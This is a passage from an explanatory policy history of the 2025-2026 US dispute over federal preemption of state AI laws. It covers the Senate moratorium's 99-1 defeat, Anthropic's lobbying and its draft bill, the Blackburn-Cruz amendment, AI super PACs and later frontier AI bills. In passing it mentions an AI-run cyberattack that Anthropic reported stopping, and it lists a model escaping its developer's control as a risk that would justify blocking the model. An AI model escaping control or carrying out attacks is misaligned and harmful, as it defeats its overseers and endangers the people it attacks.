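Amodei instead proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers. They would have to publish their policies for testing models, their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the steps they had taken to make a model safe before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published much of this voluntarily, but Amodei feared that companies might stop as their models became more powerful and they had more to lose from disclosure.

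He wanted state laws, too, to focus on transparency without being "overly prescriptive or burdensome", and he accepted that a federal standard could replace them once Congress adopted it. His disagreement with Google and OpenAI was partly about timing, because he wanted Congress to write the federal rule before it overrode the states.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that Amodei had described state regulation as much milder than it was. Chilson wrote that the leading state proposals included audits, assessments of algorithms and in some cases criminal penalties. The criticism was fair because Amodei had no way to hold states to the light rules he preferred. Mittelsteadt also thought that 50 different transparency laws could make models harder to understand, although he supported a national one. Neither objection was a reason for Congress to block the states before passing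 the federal standard that Mittelsteadt and Amodei both wanted.

### Anthropic's lobbying and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic had already been lobbying against the moratorium in private. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the federal bill that would preempt state AI laws. Anthropic declined to comment, but its lobbying filings for that quarter support the report, because they list the bill's AI provisions. The company remained a member of TechNet, which in March had asked for a moratorium on state laws about frontier models.

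Albergotti reported that White House staff had come to see Anthropic as an obstacle. At one meeting, officials complained about its lobbying and its hiring of people from the Biden administration, although it also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years also annoyed them. Albergotti expected the lobbying to make little difference because the bill faced other obstacles in Congress and the courts, but he thought it might help Anthropic recruit researchers who admired its principles. The Senate rejected the moratorium a month later, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic changed a senator's vote.

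The dispute continued after the vote. In September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California transparency bill for frontier developers. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". In October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*.

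Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency that regulates it, but Sacks used the term to accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Reason had made the same accusation in June. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of it in November, after Anthropic reported stopping a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human involvement. He said that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

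The accusation has some basis, because a law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic little and could cost a new competitor more. Amodei replied on 21 October in a post against what he called "inaccurate claims", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He stressed how often Anthropic had agreed with the administration, and said he had spoken with Trump at an energy and AI summit in July. His better answer was that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, an exemption Anthropic had supported.

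An exemption of that size protects nearly every startup, so the simplest version of the capture charge fails. It does not protect Meta, and LeCun's complaint about open models would still hold if a law made releasing them too risky for a large developer. But Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is poor evidence for either version of the charge, because leaving states free to regulate exposed Anthropic, too, to the risk of the audits and criminal penalties that Chilson described. Axios also asked whether Sacks was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from Silicon Valley's own "monied tech interests".

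### Anthropic's position on preemption in 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, Amodei wrote that the company had supported transparency laws in 2025 because it could not yet tell which risks would appear or how to test for them. He now wanted the law to require testing by outside evaluators and to let the government block dangerous models. His main example of what had changed was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious weaknesses in cybersecurity.

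This strengthens Amodei's earlier objection to a ten-year moratorium, because the rule he had recommended instead seemed inadequate to him after only one year. It also gives some support to Thierer's case for a learning period, since Amodei wrote that an early law could easily have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important risks.

Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), and published detailed terms for preemption at the same time. The federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework (Anthropic, 2026). Even then, Congress should override state law only on the particular functions it took over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Anthropic also said that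 courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

A confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, published by Politico on 16 October, was harder to reconcile with those terms. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would have preempted some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Disclosure and incident reporting are central to the state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass.

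The federal rules offered in exchange were fairly weak. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's June framework had called this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases.

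Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its framework as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Congressional offices would probably read the draft that way, and offices that start from a weak text have little reason to strengthen it on Anthropic's behalf.

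Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Encode and Anthropic had both opposed the moratorium in June 2025, but to do so they did not have to agree on how strong a federal law should be before it replaced state laws. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite that wording.

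## Populist conservatives, the failed compromise and the campaigns that followed

Removing the moratorium from the budget bill required a simple majority. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported in late June that most of the Senate's 47 Democrats wanted it out. Even if all of them voted to remove it, opponents would need four of the 53 Republicans. Unions and civil rights groups had little influence over Republican senators, but populist conservatives had much more because their audience votes in Republican primaries.

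### Why populists broke with the White House

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for H.R. 1 in May and only afterwards learned that it contained the moratorium, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. On 3 June she posted that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium and would vote against the bill if the Senate returned it with the clause intact. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so this was a serious threat. She called the clause "a poison pill" in a television interview publicised by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of the large technology companies.

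Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who heads the conservative Article III Project, made a broader case, calling the moratorium "AI amnesty" for companies that wanted to take copyrighted work, profit from harming children and silence conservatives. On *War Room*, the podcast of the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, he said the moratorium would let AI companies ignore laws in Florida and Texas against censoring conservatives. This was the weakest part of his case, because those laws cover social media companies whether people or software remove the posts, so a court might have treated them as generally applicable.

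Bannon said afterwards that he was not against AI, only against "completely unregulated AI driven by four people". Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* names the four as Sam Altman, Elon Musk, David Sacks and Dario Amodei. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, so Bannon was evidently objecting to the power of the people who run AI, whatever they thought of this bill. His colleague Joe Allen also had a religious objection. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Allen explains that he considers the attempt to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous.

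Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was among the first lawmakers to call for dropping the proposal entirely, according to a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hawley went on Bannon's podcast on 24 June and vowed to get it out of the bill.

Conservatives concerned mainly with states' rights were less opposed to the industry. The Republican governors who objected to the moratorium also endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state", but that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law the state had just passed. The Texas legislature would not meet again for two years. Obsolete also listed the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm among the opponents.

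The two groups overlapped, and Greene herself used the language of states' rights. They would probably disagree about a strict federal law that replaced state rules. A governor could object to it for the same reason as to the moratorium, but a populist who wants to restrain the companies has less reason to care which government does it. Hawley, for example, was pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on a federal AI bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

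### The Blackburn–Cruz amendment and the ELVIS Act

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to shorten it from ten years to five. Their amendment also exempted several kinds of state law by classing them as generally applicable, including laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and people's rights over their name, likeness and voice. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Trump reportedly approved of the deal.

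But a listed law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes. At 9:55 that evening, Bullock and Arnold published an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI that applied this condition to the law Blackburn most wanted to protect, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which targets AI imitations of musicians.

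If Tennessee had tried to enforce the act against a company whose software copies a singer's voice, the state would have pointed out that the amendment listed voice rights among the exemptions. The company would have replied that the act failed the burden test because it restricts almost nothing except AI, and nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies.

Tennessee might then have argued that the test applied only to the last item on the list, "common law" (law that judges develop through their decisions). Bullock and Arnold expected this argument to fail because a comma separated the test from the list, which suggested that the test applied to every item. Common law is also general by nature, so it was the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately, and a test that applied only to it would have had little effect. They concluded that the amendment would most likely not have protected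 the laws it named.

Tennessee could also have argued that a law against AI voice cloning can hardly work without burdening AI, and a sympathetic judge might have found the burden proportionate to the law's purpose. Bullock and Arnold accepted that other readings were possible. But they thought companies could probably sue under the moratorium themselves, so Tennessee would have had to win in court to keep an exemption that Blackburn thought she had already secured. The test also applied to laws that earlier drafts had exempted without it, so some laws on facial recognition and data protection might have lost their exemption.

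The R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where the idea of a moratorium began, disagreed. In *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, it argued that the list only clarified an existing exemption, and accused some critics of trying to scare people with talk of loopholes. It predicted the opposite problem, that states would stretch "generally applicable" to regulate AI under another name.

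That could have happened too, but it does not address the point about the ELVIS Act, which openly regulates AI. R Street did not explain what the burden test was for if it changed nothing, and it conceded that legislative drafting is "open to considerable interpretation". Bullock and Arnold made the stronger argument, at least in predicting years of lawsuits.

### Monday 30 June

Advocacy groups took up the analysis within hours and passed it on to Senate leaders. A coalition of more than 130 organisations argued that recent state laws "burden AI systems by design", because legislators wrote them in response to problems that AI and algorithms had created. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that even the ELVIS Act would fall under the moratorium. Cantwell's staff collected these statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium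 Amendment*, which even quoted Bannon and Davis telling their audience about a "semi-truck sized" loophole. Cantwell and fellow Democrat Ed Markey of Massachusetts filed an amendment to strike the whole provision.

According to Nguyen, Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated because he had assumed that populists would accept a deal that Blackburn accepted. Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original". The two spent hours on air urging listeners to call their senators. After Davis's first appearance, Bannon called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she withdrew from the deal.

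By 2 p.m. industry lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn might withdraw from the compromise. Bannon announced at about 6 p.m. that she had withdrawn, though a Republican aide was still telling reporters otherwise. Blackburn confirmed it two hours later, saying in a statement that the text "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 9 p.m. she filed her own amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

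Davis also tried to keep Trump from intervening. According to a news story reprinted by MarketBeat, he claimed to have texted the president and advised him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Supporters hoped for a statement from Trump at about 1 a.m. that would give wavering Republicans a reason to keep the clause. None came, and at about 4 a.m. on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

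### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Cruz voted to remove his own provision because he saw that he lacked the votes, not because he had changed his mind about state AI laws. If the Democrats held together, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky brought the opponents to 50 votes, and Susan Collins of Maine made 51. Woolf also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the Republican opponents, so if every senator had followed their earlier position, the vote might have been about 52 to 48.

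Once the moratorium was certain to lose, Republicans gained nothing by voting for it and would have had to defend the vote to their constituents. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the moratorium, described the near-unanimous result as a way to save face. The margin is better evidence that few Republicans would defend the measure in public without political cover from Trump than it is of overwhelming bipartisan rejection, which opponents have since cited it to prove.

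### Who defeated the moratorium

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen much the same, saying that events "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". His testimony is the most persuasive for the two men because he had lobbied against the moratorium himself and might have been expected to credit his own side.

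Most of the other evidence comes from Bannon and Davis. Davis said that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators' offices, an average of 90 per senator. That is noticeable, but not obviously enough to change a vote. Davis also said that Trump stayed silent on his advice, but no one else has said so. Blackburn's spokeswoman disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to abandon the deal, though any senator would have reason to avoid seeming easily pressured by a podcaster.

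Transformer, a newsletter that covers AI policy, gave more credit to Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. It argued that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without their work. Axios traced the defeat further back, to Cruz's decision to tie the moratorium to broadband money.

These accounts are easier to reconcile than the people giving them suggest. The legal analysis appeared the night before Davis called the compromise worse than the original, and the loophole he described on air was the one Bullock and Arnold had found. Blackburn's statement named children and creators, the groups Bullock and Arnold considered at risk, and then conservatives, Davis's main concern. The lawyers probably gave her a reason to withdraw, and the populists made it politically safe. But her vote would not have been decisive without the broader opposition that had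 built up since May.

Transformer doubted that the result was much of a victory for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted laws on children and artists. Transformer thought a moratorium covering only state laws on extreme risks, like California's vetoed SB 1047, would probably have passed.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said within days that he would look for another route to preemption. In November 2025 Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led an effort to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Their main targets were new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

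This time Trump spoke up, posting on 18 November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Congress still left state AI laws alone in the defence bill it passed in December, which covered the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies, Tech Policy Press reported.

Trump then acted without Congress. That month he issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Because a president cannot cancel state laws by order, it directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some of the remaining BEAD money from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. Cruz had also chosen BEAD money as leverage in June. But a later president can revoke an executive order, so it gives companies much less certainty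 than a statute.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

Supporters of preemption also tried to influence congressional elections. Woolf reported that on 26 August 2025 a group including Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged $200 million to two new super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta aimed its own super PACs at state elections, so totals for congressional races exclude that money.

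The largest network in the congressional races was Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

A rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the advocacy group Higher Ground Institute. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the company prohibited spending the money on elections. The restriction has limited force because a political network can use Anthropic's money to pay for its other work and save other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei also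 gave $1 million of his own money to a pro-regulation super PAC. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported no such condition on that donation.

The two networks fought hardest over the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him, depending on the count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had punished an author of a state AI law, as it intended, but it did not get a friendlier candidate.

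By October, Leading the Future was in trouble. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. It was even spending $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

In the November general election the network entered three competitive races and lost them all. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it reportedly spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, according to press accounts. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general-election money went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that such spending raises a super PAC's win rate without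 changing who gets elected.

The Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans, most of whom lost. Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 1047 and will now be able to vote on whether Congress overrides the state laws he wrote. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent money against a combined ten candidates, all of whom lost.

Gage put spending by the pro-industry super PACs at $27.9 million and by those favouring regulation at $44.4 million. Stan, using a different tracker, put the combined total at $79 million. On either count, the industry's super PACs had not achieved the dominance that seemed likely when they launched.

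The results are weaker evidence of voters' views on preemption than the winners would like. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress, so most Republicans in close races were likely to lose regardless of who paid for their advertisements. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of voters' anger to data centres, and a voter who dislikes one being built nearby may have no view on whether Congress or the states should regulate AI models.

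### Where preemption stands in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had said in 2025 that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing", and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its preemption clause applied to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The clause was close to what TechNet and Andreessen Horowitz had requested in March 2025, except that the draft also included federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

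Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he still thought its preemption was sweeping enough to make the bill "net-negative as written". The draft closely resembled the narrower bargain that Transformer's writer had expected to pass a year earlier, but neither passed. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

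Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act after the election. It sets a federal minimum that states may exceed, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a federal floor. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

It is one of three serious frontier AI bills reviewed on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The others are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

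*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared in October that Republicans, who keep their majorities until January, would use the weeks after the election to push through their own AI bill. An ordinary bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, Republicans will also lose the power to pass a reconciliation bill alone, so even a moratorium that satisfied the Byrd Rule would need Democratic votes.
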